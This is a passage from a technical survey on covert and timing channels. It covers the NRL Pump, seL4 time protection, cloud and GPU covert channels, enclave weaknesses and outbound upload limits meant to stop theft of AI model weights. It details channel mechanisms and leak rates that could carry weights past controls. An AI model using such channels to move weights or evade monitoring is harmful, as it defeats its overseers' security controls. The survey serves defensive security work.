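The buffer grows in proportion to the interval, so halving the leak rate doubles the memory needed. The limit Gligor had proposed for his session key, 0.002 bits per second, would need about 25 gigabytes under the first rule and 500 megabytes under the last. Twenty-five gigabytes of memory would have been very expensive in 1997 but is a small expense today.

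### Data diodes and devices in use

A data diode removes the return path altogether. For example, a fibre-optic link can have only a transmitter at the low end and only a receiver at the high end. A Trojan horse on the high machine then has no way to signal back through the link, so there is no leak rate to calculate.

The sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. It can send each message several times to improve the odds, but it cannot detect whether the high machine was switched off or had run out of space. Ogurtsov and colleagues noted that even with a buffer, such a link is either unreliable or restricted to precise data rates. A diode therefore suits a steady stream of sensor readings better than a database that needs every update, because the next reading soon replaces a lost one.

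The direction of the diode also matters. Owl Cyber Defense's *Unidirectional Network Data Diode for Secure Navy Ship-to-Shore Operations* describes a device that carries up to 1 gigabit per second from a ship's protected network to the shore and lets nothing back in. This protects the ship's engines and steering from outside attackers, but it does not confine data, because a Trojan horse on board could leak data at the full gigabit per second. A diode that points inward would stop such a leak, but it would not work for a machine that has to send answers out, such as one that serves an AI model.

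The Naval Research Laboratory developed the Pump into a dedicated device meant to connect ordinary commercial computers. The device needed certification and accreditation before the US military could add it to its networks. Its design and certification requirements do not show that it was widely used, and the use of one-way connections is better documented. *The Saga of the One-Way Wire*, by Lovato and Miller, describes one between unclassified and classified systems at the Naval Oceanographic Office. Computer security specialists usually reacted with "You can't do that!" when Lovato and Miller discussed the idea with them.

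More recent designs also use hardware to control the direction or content of a transfer. A Navy engineer patented a link that sends data from an unclassified network to a classified one as visible light through open air, according to C4ISRNET's *Navy researcher patents fiber optics without fiber* (2015). Help Net Security's *Everfox HSV-T protects data transfer between classified and unclassified networks* (2025) describes a commercial field device that removes threats from data passing through it. This protects the receiving network but does not by itself stop a Trojan horse from signalling through the timing of messages.

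### Why zero capacity can still be unsafe

Both versions of the Pump limit capacity, which is a long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang argued in 1994 that capacity alone was not enough to judge whether a system was safe, because a channel can have zero capacity and still leak a short message perfectly.

In their example, the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate is:

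*n* ÷ (2^*n* − 1) bits per tick

This approaches zero as *n* grows, which makes the capacity zero. But every bit arrives without error, and the first four take only 15 ticks. If a tick lasts one millisecond, longer messages take this long:

| Length of message | Time to send |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 millisecond |
| 8 bits | 0.26 seconds |
| 16 bits | 66 seconds |
| 24 bits | 4.7 hours |
| 32 bits | 50 days |
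| 64 bits | 585 million years |

The channel can send the answer to a yes-or-no question almost at once. It would never finish sending Gligor's 64-bit session key, but it could send 24 bits during an eight-hour session, leaving 40, few enough for a thief to find by trial and error.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a second test, the small message criterion, for use alongside capacity. The system's owner decides how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. Accuracy matters because a message may be harmless once it contains enough errors. They suggested no figures, but thought owners should set a tighter criterion for more sensitive data.

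Suppose an owner decides that a thief must not be able to get 8 bits in eight hours with 95 percent accuracy. The zero-capacity channel would leak that much in about a quarter of a second. A steady channel of 0.0002 bits per second meets the requirement even though its capacity is higher, because it leaks fewer than 6 bits in eight hours. But the zero-capacity channel is safer for one of Gligor's satellite images, because it would never get past the first few dozen bits, while the steady channel would leak the whole image in about 330 years.

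The same problem affects the original Pump. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) models the device in certain situations and describes a way to leak data through it. If the Pump's random delays have a maximum, the leak can continue at a steady rate for as long as the programs run. If they have no maximum, the long-run rate is zero, but a finite number of bits still gets through. Kang and Moskowitz chose delays with no maximum, but they expected that a real Pump would eventually have to time out and send its acknowledgement, which sets a maximum.

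Moskowitz and Kang still considered capacity a good measure for very long files that leak over a long time, which would include model weights.

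## The seL4 kernel: proofs of isolation and the timing channels they leave out

The Pump's designers put programs of different classifications on separate machines. The developers of seL4, at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, addressed the harder case of programs that share a processor but must not communicate. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel that provides only a few basic services, such as switching between programs, managing memory and passing messages. Device drivers and everything else run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel has 8,830 lines of C, few enough for its developers to prove theorems about all of them.

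Lampson had doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel through a supervisor of even moderate complexity. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, came close to doing so for storage channels. Their computer-checked proof shows that a correctly configured seL4 system has no storage channels through any state the kernel handles. It does not cover timing channels.

### What the proof establishes

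When the system starts, an initial program divides the memory into partitions, sets up any one-way links between them and then deletes itself. The proof applies from that moment, and it holds even if all the programs in all the partitions are malicious and work together. A partition can hold a single small program or a whole copy of Linux.

The property, a form of noninterference, requires that a partition's secrets never affect the contents of another partition to which it has no direct or indirect permitted link. It does not hide from the other partition how many turns the first has had, because the schedule is fixed and public.

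Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification of the kernel. To extend the result to the C code, they relied on an earlier proof, which had taken about 25 person-years, that the code does only what the specification allows. The code can still leak information if the specification allows too much. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number function whose specification lets it return any integer. Code that returned a secret would satisfy that specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every choice that the specification left open and whose result a program could see, which took 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

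The proof uncovered channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. One channel involved capabilities, the tokens a program needs to use objects. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability for it disappears, so a program could delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel without rewriting the kernel, by requiring the initial program to leave a spare copy of each such capability where no partition could reach it. No partition could then delete the last one.

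The proof imposes several other conditions:

- The machine has one processor, and the partitions take turns of fixed length in a fixed order.
- Only the timer can interrupt a program, so drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data.
- Devices cannot write directly to memory.
- Nobody can remove a link between partitions once the system is running.

Murray and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, 450 lines of assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work extended the correctness proof to the compiled program. The assumption about hardware matters even for storage channels. If a new processor had extra registers that the kernel was not written to clear, two partitions could use them to communicate and the proof would still hold.

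The model represents time only as a count of timer ticks. A program that calls the kernel just before its turn ends can delay the next partition, because the kernel finishes handling the call before it switches. The proof does not rule out this channel or any channel through the processor's caches. Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully close timing channels on ordinary modern hardware, and that owners could at best reduce their rates to suit the risk.

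### Measuring the cache channel

Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, measured how much seL4 leaked through timing. They collected about 2,000 hours of observations over a year, mostly of a channel through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Two programs that take turns on a processor can communicate through it like this:

1. The receiver goes through an array as large as the cache, filling the cache with its own data.
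2. The sender uses enough of its own memory to push out a chosen number of the receiver's blocks.
3. The receiver goes through its array again and counts how many blocks it reaches before its turn ends. Missing blocks take longer to fetch, so a low count means that the sender pushed out many.

The receiver needs no clock, because the scheduler ends each turn after one millisecond. Each observation takes three turns, one for the sender and two for parts of the receiver, and conveys about 7 bits. The channel therefore carries roughly 2,300 bits per second, more than twice the rate of the bus-contention channel in the VAX.

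Cock and colleagues tried two countermeasures. One ends each turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that the end of a turn no longer works as a clock. Like Lipner's virtual time, this helps only if the receiver has no other clock. Implementing this countermeasure on ARM processors required changing only 18 lines of the kernel.

The other countermeasure, cache colouring, divides the cache. Part of a memory page's address determines which section of the cache, or colour, can hold that page. If the kernel gives two partitions pages of different colours, neither can push out the other's data. Colouring cannot divide the smallest caches, which are closest to the processor, so the kernel empties (flushes) them whenever it switches partitions.

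The table gives the rates in bits per second:

| Processor | Released | No countermeasure | Fixed instructions per turn | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale i.MX31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| TI AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Freescale i.MX6 | 2011 | 2,100 | not tested | 12 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

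The Intel figures are for two-millisecond turns. With one-millisecond turns and improved colouring, the Intel rate fell from 3,000 to 120 bits per second.

Newer processors were generally harder to protect, but complexity mattered more than age. The Intel chip of 2007 leaked more than the simpler ARM chips of 2010 and 2011. On the simple chips, a turn of 100,000 instructions let the receiver reach exactly 10,000 blocks, whatever the sender did. The Exynos, however, apparently waits to end a turn until the stream of instructions pauses, as it does on a cache miss. The turn ended about 120 cycles late with no competition for the cache and about 40 cycles late with heavy competition, a difference the receiver could count.

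Colouring also left parts of the Exynos shared, including a small cache of address translations called the TLB. Flushing the TLB at every switch reduced the leak from 27 to 25 bits per second, and Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the remaining leak. At that rate, a 1,024-bit key would take about 41 seconds to leak. Gligor's collection of 10,000 satellite images would take almost 27 years to leak, compared with about 100 days without the countermeasures.

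These rates also depend on what the receiver measures. On the AM3358, colouring had reduced the channel to 5 bits per second, but when Cock and colleagues used the processor's cycle counter to time a waiting loop in the receiver, they got 2,900 bits per second. A difference of a few cycles determined whether the loop ended at once or ran for a whole extra turn, which greatly amplified a tiny signal. The counter was itself a channel, because it skipped a cycle whenever the processor wrongly predicted which way a program would branch. The measured rates therefore don't rule out a higher rate with a better receiver, and Digital's test of fuzzy time has the same weakness.

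Cock and colleagues also tested a leak across a network. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took slightly different times to reject two specially altered packets, depending on their encrypted contents. An attacker on an adjacent machine could tell the packets apart almost every time. An attacker 12,000 kilometres away could do so from a single reply more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing, so random network delays were poor protection. OpenSSL's own fix reduced the adjacent attacker's success to 62 percent. Using seL4 to hold each reply until a set time reduced it to 57 percent and used less processor time.

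### Time protection

Caches are only one source of timing channels. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) points out that any hidden state in a processor can create a channel if it depends on what ran earlier and affects how fast later code runs. Examples include prefetchers, which load data before a program needs it, and branch predictors.

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, proposed that operating systems should stop one security domain from affecting another's speed, just as they already stop it from reading another's memory. A domain is a group of programs that the security policy treats alike. Their version of seL4 works as follows:

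1. The initial program divides the memory by colour and gives each domain its own colours, which also divides the larger caches.
2. It makes a separate copy of the kernel for each domain, in that domain's memory. The copies share only about 9.5 kilobytes of data.
3. When a domain's turn ends, the kernel blocks that domain's interrupts and switches to the next domain's copy of the kernel.
4. The kernel flushes the small caches, the TLB and the branch predictor, which it cannot divide.
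5. It reads all the shared kernel data, so that the data is in the cache whatever the previous domain did.
6. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the turn ended, and only then starts the next domain.

Ge and colleagues showed that information leaks when some of these steps are left out. When domains had separate colours but shared one kernel, a sender could signal at 395 bits per second by choosing which system calls to make, since each call brought different parts of the kernel into the cache. When domains shared interrupts, a Trojan horse could set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn and send 0.9 bits per turn. The wait in step 6 is necessary because flushing takes longer when a program has changed a lot of data in the cache. Without it, a sender on an ARM processor could use the length of the flush to send 1.4 bits at a time.

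They then tested each shared part of an Intel Haswell processor. The table gives the leak in thousandths of a bit per observation, along with the largest result that they would expect from measurement noise alone:

| Shared part | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Small instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
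| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Only the second-level cache still had a clear leak, and getting one bit through it would take about 20 observations. On an older ARM processor, the tests found no remaining leak in any part.

The test could not reliably detect leaks below a thousandth of a bit per observation. Ge and colleagues called such leaks negligible, but that depends on the secret. The test of the shared kernel made 500 observations per second, so a leak at the limit of detection would carry half a bit per second. That is five times the Orange Book's threshold for auditing and enough to reveal a 64-bit key in about two minutes.

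With half the cache and the longer switches, time protection slowed a set of standard test programs by an average of only 3.4 percent on the Intel processor and 1.1 percent on the ARM. The largest slowdowns were 11 percent on the Intel and 7 percent on the ARM. Flushing every cache at each switch would have closed the remaining Intel leak, but each switch would have taken about 270 microseconds instead of 30.

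### What the hardware must provide

Ge and colleagues traced most of the remaining Intel leak to the data prefetcher. Turning it off reduced the leak from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit. The rest probably came from the instruction prefetcher, which they could not turn off.

This is a general problem for operating systems. A processor's instruction set specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Caches and predictors affect only speed, so manufacturers can leave them out of the specification and change them between models. The kernel may then have no instruction for clearing them. On the Intel machine, Ge and colleagues had to clear the small caches by loading a cache-sized block of data and following a long chain of jumps. This relied on undocumented behaviour, and they called the method brittle.

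The seL4 researchers asked manufacturers for a new contract under which the operating system could divide or flush every shared part of the processor. Flushing works only for parts that domains use in turn. If two domains run at the same time on different cores, the hardware has to divide whatever they share. No mainstream processor could divide the bus, so the channel Hu had found in the VAX was still open. Intel offered a way to limit each core's use of memory bandwidth, but the limits were only approximate. To confine a Trojan horse, the system's owner therefore had to use one core or make all the cores run the same domain at any given time.

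Peter Neumann, who had argued for separate processors in 1992, argued more broadly in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024) that no operating system can be trustworthy on untrustworthy hardware. He criticised the Orange Book for relying mainly on software and presuming that the hardware was sound.

Wistoff and colleagues built part of what Ge and colleagues asked for by adding an instruction, *fence.t*, to an open-source processor based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement. The instruction clears all the hidden state inside the core, then waits until a set minimum time has passed. According to Buckley and colleagues, it closed every known channel of this kind on that processor. It enlarged the core by 0.4 percent and took no longer than flushing the small data cache alone. It does not divide the bus or the larger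 caches outside the core.

### Proving that timing channels are absent

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that time protection can be proved on hardware that honours such a contract. The proof would need to show that one domain can never change the hardware state on which another domain's speed depends. This turns a question about timing into one about storage, so the proof would not need to predict how long anything takes.

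A program's effect on a cache depends on the order in which it uses memory, and modern processors rearrange that order in ways their manufacturers do not specify. Buckley and colleagues therefore replaced the exact sequence with a set of "touched addresses", which contains every memory location that a domain might use during its turn. If the whole set lies within the domain's own share of memory, the order does not matter. The set can safely include locations the domain never uses, as long as they belong to that domain.

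The theorem establishes that the system has time protection if a model of the kernel tracks touched addresses correctly and the hardware meets certain requirements. It covers only a single core and domains that cannot communicate at all. The proof also had to fit into seL4's existing proofs, which run to well over a million lines and were not written with timing in mind.

In June 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reported that the original plan, to check the touched addresses throughout the kernel's specification, had broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places, even after the team had repaired others. The team instead aimed to prove one general rule, that the kernel's objects never refer to anything outside their domain's fixed set of addresses. The proof of this rule for the specification was still in progress, and the team had yet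 to extend it to the C code, so seL4's timing channels still had to be assessed by measurement.

Sison's group is also working on one-way links between domains, which recreate the Pump's problem inside a single machine. Suppose an unclassified domain writes data to a page of memory that a secret domain may read. When the secret domain reads the page, it can push some of the unclassified domain's data out of the cache, and the unclassified domain can detect the delay when it next uses the page. The secret domain can therefore signal back by choosing whether to read.

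A student in the group, Varun Sethu, tested three remedies in 2025. Copying the data into separate memory was slow, and reserving part of the cache for the shared page wasted space. Displacing the page from the cache by loading other data still left a leak. The group has since moved to a RISC-V design whose largest cache the kernel can divide and flush one part at a time. In June 2026 the group was still adding the fixed waiting time to these flushes, and planned to prove afterwards that the links carry nothing backwards.

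## Hardware enclaves on shared processors and AI chips

seL4 suits an owner who can choose the operating system. A customer who rents part of a machine in a cloud data centre usually has to accept the provider's hypervisor, which controls everything above it. A hardware enclave lets such a customer process secret data without trusting the provider's software. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and refuses the host's requests to read or change what is inside. Some enclaves hold a single program, while others, such as those that Intel's TDX technology creates, hold a whole virtual machine.

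The customer also needs to know that the enclave is real before sending it any secrets. The processor provides an attestation, a statement that identifies the software it has loaded and is signed with a key held in the hardware. The customer can check the signature without trusting the host.

Lampson's customer trusted the supervisor but not the service, whereas an enclave's customer trusts the program inside but not the supervisor. An enclave keeps the host out, but it does not stop the program inside from leaking data. Attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is free of malicious code, so a program with a Trojan horse passes the check if the customer approved it without noticing. Encrypting the enclave's memory may even help the Trojan horse, because the host cannot inspect that memory for stolen data.

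### Side channels and covert channels

An enclave on a shared processor can also leak through timing. In a side channel, a program leaks unintentionally because its use of the hardware depends on its secrets and an attacker can observe the effect. In a covert channel, the sender cooperates with the receiver. Hunger, Kazdagli and colleagues, in *Understanding Contention-Based Channels and Using Them for Defense*, give as examples an encryption library that inadvertently reveals its key and a malicious document reader that deliberately signals what it has read.

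Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, used a timing side channel on a graphics processor to recover a complete 128-bit encryption key. The program they timed looked up values in a table at positions that depended on the key, and some combinations of positions took longer to read than others. A programmer can prevent this kind of leak by writing code that takes the same time whatever the key is, but this doesn't stop a Trojan horse, which can vary its timing on purpose.

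As Hunger and colleagues point out, the capacity of a covert channel is an upper bound on what the same hardware can leak as a side channel. A sender who is trying to communicate can transmit at least as much information as a victim who leaks it unintentionally.

### Channels between customers of a cloud

To use a covert channel in a cloud, an attacker needs a Trojan horse in the victim's virtual machine and a receiver in another virtual machine on the same hardware. The attacker can rent the receiver's virtual machine like any other customer, and the receiver can send the data out over its own network connection.

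For some years, these channels seemed too slow to matter. *Whispers in the Hyper-space* (Wu, Xu and Wang, 2013) describes an early cache channel on Amazon's EC2 cloud that carried 0.2 bits per second, a rate acceptable by Orange Book standards. A later one carried 3.2 bits per second, but about 9 percent of the bits were wrong, which reduced its capacity to about 1.8 bits per second. Similar channels on ordinary computers had reached hundreds of kilobytes per second. Cache channels were much harder to use between virtual machines, because neither program could determine which part of the physical cache its memory occupied, and the hypervisor often ran another customer's machine between the sender's turn and the receiver's. The two programs might also run on processors that shared no cache.

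Wu and colleagues used the path to main memory instead. Certain instructions on Intel-compatible processors hold up memory access for the whole machine while they run. The sender signals by running or not running these instructions, and the receiver detects the signal by timing its own memory accesses. The method is similar to the bus-contention channel that Hu had described on the VAX, but it also worked on a newer machine without a single shared bus.

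In the laboratory, the channel carried about 750 bits per second, with fewer than one wrong bit in a thousand. On EC2's cheapest virtual machines, it carried about 340 bits per second until Amazon's limits on processor time interrupted the programs. With stronger error correction, it kept working through the interruptions at an average of 108 bits per second. Heavy memory traffic from eight other virtual machines stopped the channel in the laboratory, but ordinary programs rarely produce that much traffic for long.

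In 2017, Maurice, Weber and colleagues reported much higher rates on the same cloud, EC2, in *Hello from the Other Side*. Their cache channel carried about 45 kilobytes, or 360,000 bits, per second without errors. The main difficulty was that the receiver missed bits when it was not running and read extra ones when the sender was not running, so they adapted methods that wireless networks use for similar problems. The channel was reliable enough to carry an SSH session, an encrypted remote login that even a tiny error rate would have broken.

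In *Microarchitectural Minefields* (2018), Sullivan, Arias and colleagues measured a covert channel between virtual machines that shared a processor core, at 1.28 million bits per second on EC2 and 1.49 million on Google's cloud. Such a core can run two programs at once. When one program reads from memory, the core checks whether a recent write to the same address is still waiting, but it compares only the last 12 bits of the addresses. The other program can therefore delay the read by writing to a different address that ends in the same 12 bits. To get two accounts onto one core, Sullivan and colleagues started ten virtual machines from each, then added more from one account, five at a time, until a machine from each account shared a core.

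A provider can close this channel by never letting two customers share a core. The cloud measurements date from 2013 to 2018 and don't establish what the same clouds leak today.

Blurring the clock does not stop every channel of this kind. In *Covert Channels through Random Number Generator*, Evtyushkin and Ponomarev used the hardware random number generator shared by all the cores of an Intel processor. The generator keeps only a few numbers ready, and a request made when none are left immediately returns a failure notice. A sender can signal by using up the numbers or leaving some, much as programs on Secure Xenix could signal by filling a table. The receiver needs no clock because it only has to check whether its request failed. Evtyushkin and Ponomarev estimated rates of 7,000 to 200,000 bits per second, depending on the system and its load, and the channel worked between virtual machines.

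The surest defence is separate hardware, which Proctor and Neumann recommended and cloud providers sell. Wu and colleagues report that in August 2012 Amazon charged 23.5 percent more per hour for virtual machines that shared no hardware with other customers, plus a fixed fee of $10 an hour in each region. A customer with 20 small machines paid about six times the normal price. For a customer with thousands, the fixed fee would have added little to the 23.5 percent premium.

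The customer then has to trust the provider not to put anyone else on the machine, by mistake or after a break-in. Hunger and colleagues proposed a way to check this, based on the fact that a receiver on a shared cache cannot read a bit without overwriting it. The customer leaves data in the cache and watches for signs that someone has displaced it. A careful attacker might notice the check and pause, so the detector imitates the activity of a normal program.

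### Channels in graphics processors

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. A large model needs several GPUs, and Nvidia links its GPUs through fast connections called NVLink. Researchers have found covert channels between programs on the same GPU and between programs on linked GPUs.

The fastest of these channels operates within a single chip. Han and Talbot studied the unit that handles reads and writes for a group of the GPU's processing cores. Two programs running on the same group at the same time compete for this unit, and each can measure the delay this causes. The channel carried 20 million bits per second on Nvidia's V100 and 44 million on the H100, two generations later, which is consistent with Gligor's warning about faster hardware.

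These programs shared the GPU through a feature designed for running programs side by side. Nvidia also offers a stricter option that divides one GPU into partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two channels between such partitions on the GH200, a module that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The GPU counts how often it uses each region of the ordinary processor's memory and moves the most used regions into its own memory. All the partitions share a limited set of counters, so a sender can take over a counter that the receiver was using. The receiver then detects that its data has not moved when it should have.

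This channel carried 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5 percent of the bits wrong. A version that used twice as many groups of counters carried 15,500 bits per second, but about 5 percent were wrong. By the standard formula for random errors, that leaves a capacity of about 11,000 bits per second. The other channel, through the software driver that the partitions share, carried 8,100 bits per second.

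Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the side-channel leakage was coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. They replied that their attack did not need shared NVLink. Nvidia's point about coarse leakage is partly valid for side channels. An observer could tell which AI model a neighbour was running about nine times in ten and estimate the length of its input to within about five tokens (word fragments), but could not read the input or the weights. The point is much weaker for covert channels, because the sender chooses what to transmit.

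The sender and receiver can be on different chips if the GPUs are linked. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a server with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Each GPU caches data from its own memory, even when the request comes from another GPU. A program on one GPU can therefore push data out of a second GPU's cache, and a program on the second GPU can detect that the data is gone. This channel carried 3.95 megabytes, or about 32 million bits, per second.

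The NVLink connection is a slower channel. When two programs send data over the same link, each slows the other down. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) reports 45,500 bits per second between two V100s, and *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 70,600, with almost 5 percent of bits wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also found a side channel between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud. Each virtual machine had its own GPUs, but unused NVLink connections still joined them, and one customer could read counters that included the other's traffic. Nvidia had released a driver update that could restrict access to the counters, but customers could install any version, so an attacker could install an old one regardless of what the victim had done.

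The table shows how long some of these channels would take to leak one terabyte, the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. The times do not account for errors, which would make the leaks somewhat slower.

| What the programs share | Where | Bits per second | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to main memory | Amazon EC2 | 108 | 2,300 years |
| GPU's memory counters | Partitions of one GH200 | 8,500 | 30 years |
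| NVLink connection | Linked GPUs | 70,600 | 3.6 years |
| Processor cache | Amazon EC2 | 360,000 | 8 months |
| Processor core | Google's cloud | 1.49 million | 2 months |
| GPU cache | Linked P100s | 32 million | 3 days |
| GPU's read and write unit | One H100 | 44 million | 2 days |

The size of the weights protects them well against the slowest of these channels but hardly at all against the fastest. All of these channels need a receiver on the same machine, which an owner can remove by reserving whole machines for the model and letting no other program run on them. The Trojan horse then has to get the data out through the network, the model's answers or some physical effect.

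### Enclaves on AI chips

An enclave on the main processor is little use to an AI model if the weights lose their protection when they reach the GPU. Nvidia extended enclaves to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept them in its successor, Blackwell. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, tested Nvidia's GPU enclaves on two types of Blackwell server.

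In their set-up, Intel's TDX protects a virtual machine on the main processor and Nvidia's hardware protects a region of the GPU's memory. Neither side can read the other's protected memory, so data crosses like this:

1. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a buffer that both sides can reach. The host can see the buffer, but not what the data means.
2. The GPU copies the encrypted data from the buffer.
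3. The GPU decrypts the data and stores it in its protected region.

Data inside that region is not encrypted. The GPU relies on a hardware firewall that blocks access from outside, so calculations run at almost full speed. Moving data into or out of the region is slow, and the servers answered 13 to 27 percent fewer requests to a language model than without the protection. Yin and Wang recovered much of this loss by changing how the software schedules its transfers.

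Large models raise a further problem because they run on several GPUs joined by switches. On Blackwell servers, the host runs the software that controls the switches and can divide the GPUs among customers. A customer can use attestation to check the main processor and the GPUs, but cannot yet verify the switches' control software or how it has routed the connections. The customer must therefore still trust the host for part of the machine, although enclaves were meant to make that trust unnecessary.

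Outsiders also struggle to check Nvidia's design. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), most of the system is either built into the GPU or available only as compiled programs, so researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could look for weaknesses. Attestation can confirm that a GPU is running Nvidia's approved software, but the customer still has to trust the quality of that software.

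Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, judged current AI chips against a much more demanding standard. Their draft describes defences that could plausibly stop the most capable states from stealing AI models. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They want the AI chip to protect the weights from such an attacker even if the host machine is compromised.

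Thiergart and colleagues want a chip that can block the host's access to the chip's memory on its own. Blackwell does not meet this requirement, because its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the host processor's enclave. If that enclave fails, the GPU's protection can fail too. In Orange Book terms, the host processor is part of the GPU's trusted computing base.

They also found that current chips cannot prevent what they call composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are each authorised on their own. For example, one approved operation might copy some weights into a buffer, and another might send out whatever the buffer contains. Neither looks suspicious alone, and checking the signature on each would not reveal the leak. This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem, because the software that leaks the data is authorised to run.

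The draft suggests two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design that removes the host processor from the trusted computing base and has the chip's built-in software verify the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. The other is for the model's owner to combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together. Owners could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it might complicate their software.

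### Physical attacks and emissions

Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial enclaves exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which set out the attacks a product should resist. An enclave is meant to protect a customer from the provider's software, but the provider's staff can also open the machine.

Three attacks from the autumn of 2025, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploited this exclusion. In each, researchers placed an inexpensive circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. Together, the attacks defeated protections in Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and some recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as an enclave, and the customer will then send it the secrets. Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind were outside their threat models.

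A forged attestation is worse for model weights than any covert channel in the table, because the attacker receives the whole model at full network speed. Forgery also threatens models on GPUs, whose isolation depends on the host processor. The danger is greatest for an owner who rents machines in someone else's building. An owner who controls the building can restrict who touches the hardware, and the SL5 draft would require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is near it.

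*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) showed, with a laboratory prototype and small models, that modified hardware could also leak weights by radio without anyone touching it while it runs. Such a leak would bypass any limit on traffic through a network cable. The prototype did not include an AI chip, and the weights came from outside the prototype, so the experiment does not establish how fast a data-centre GPU could leak a large model.

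The SL5 draft nevertheless treats emissions as a serious threat. It calls for shielding around the rooms and racks that hold the weights, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless devices. It also requires the owner to inspect and test components before installing them, since an attacker could have altered a chip at the factory. An owner who limits traffic on the network cable still needs these measures, because the limit applies only to data that leaves through the cable.

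## Limits on outbound traffic from systems that hold model weights

A thief who defeats every protection on an AI chip still has to get the weights out of the building. An outbound limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, whatever software the thief controls inside. The cap covers everything that programs send through the network cable, so the owner does not have to find and slow each channel separately, which the developers of Secure Xenix had to do.

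In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping uploads from the servers that hold an AI model's weights, and compressing the model's answers so that the cap could be tighter. He gave about a 60 percent chance that this would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had set outbound limits. The SL5 draft of March 2026 would go further and build the cap into hardware.

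### A model and a key under the same limit

The protection comes almost entirely from the size of the weights. The table shows how long an illustrative one-terabyte model (8 × 10^12 bits) and a 256-bit encryption key would take to leave under four different limits, if a thief could use all of the permitted traffic:

| Outbound limit | 256-bit key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
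| 100 bits/s | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 million bits/s | 0.3 milliseconds | 93 days |
| 1 billion bits/s | 0.3 microseconds | 2.2 hours |

A limit of a million bits per second is 500 million times the rate that Gligor proposed for a session key, yet a thief would still need three months to copy the model's weights. The limit allows 10.8 gigabytes of outbound traffic a day, which leaves room for useful work. Karvonen (2024) made a similar calculation for GPT-4 in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. He estimated the weights at 2 terabytes, so copying them out at 1 gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days.

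### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic announced its limits on outbound traffic when it released Claude Opus 4. They are among more than 100 security controls under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which it applies to models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Many of the other controls follow established practice, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the outbound limits as a more unusual, experimental control.

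The limits work together with detection. Sending data out quickly causes an unusual rise in traffic, which security systems can detect and block, while sending it slowly forces a thief to stay inside the system for longer, with more chances of being caught. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed.

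To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its systems, and it says this improved its ability to detect attacks. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

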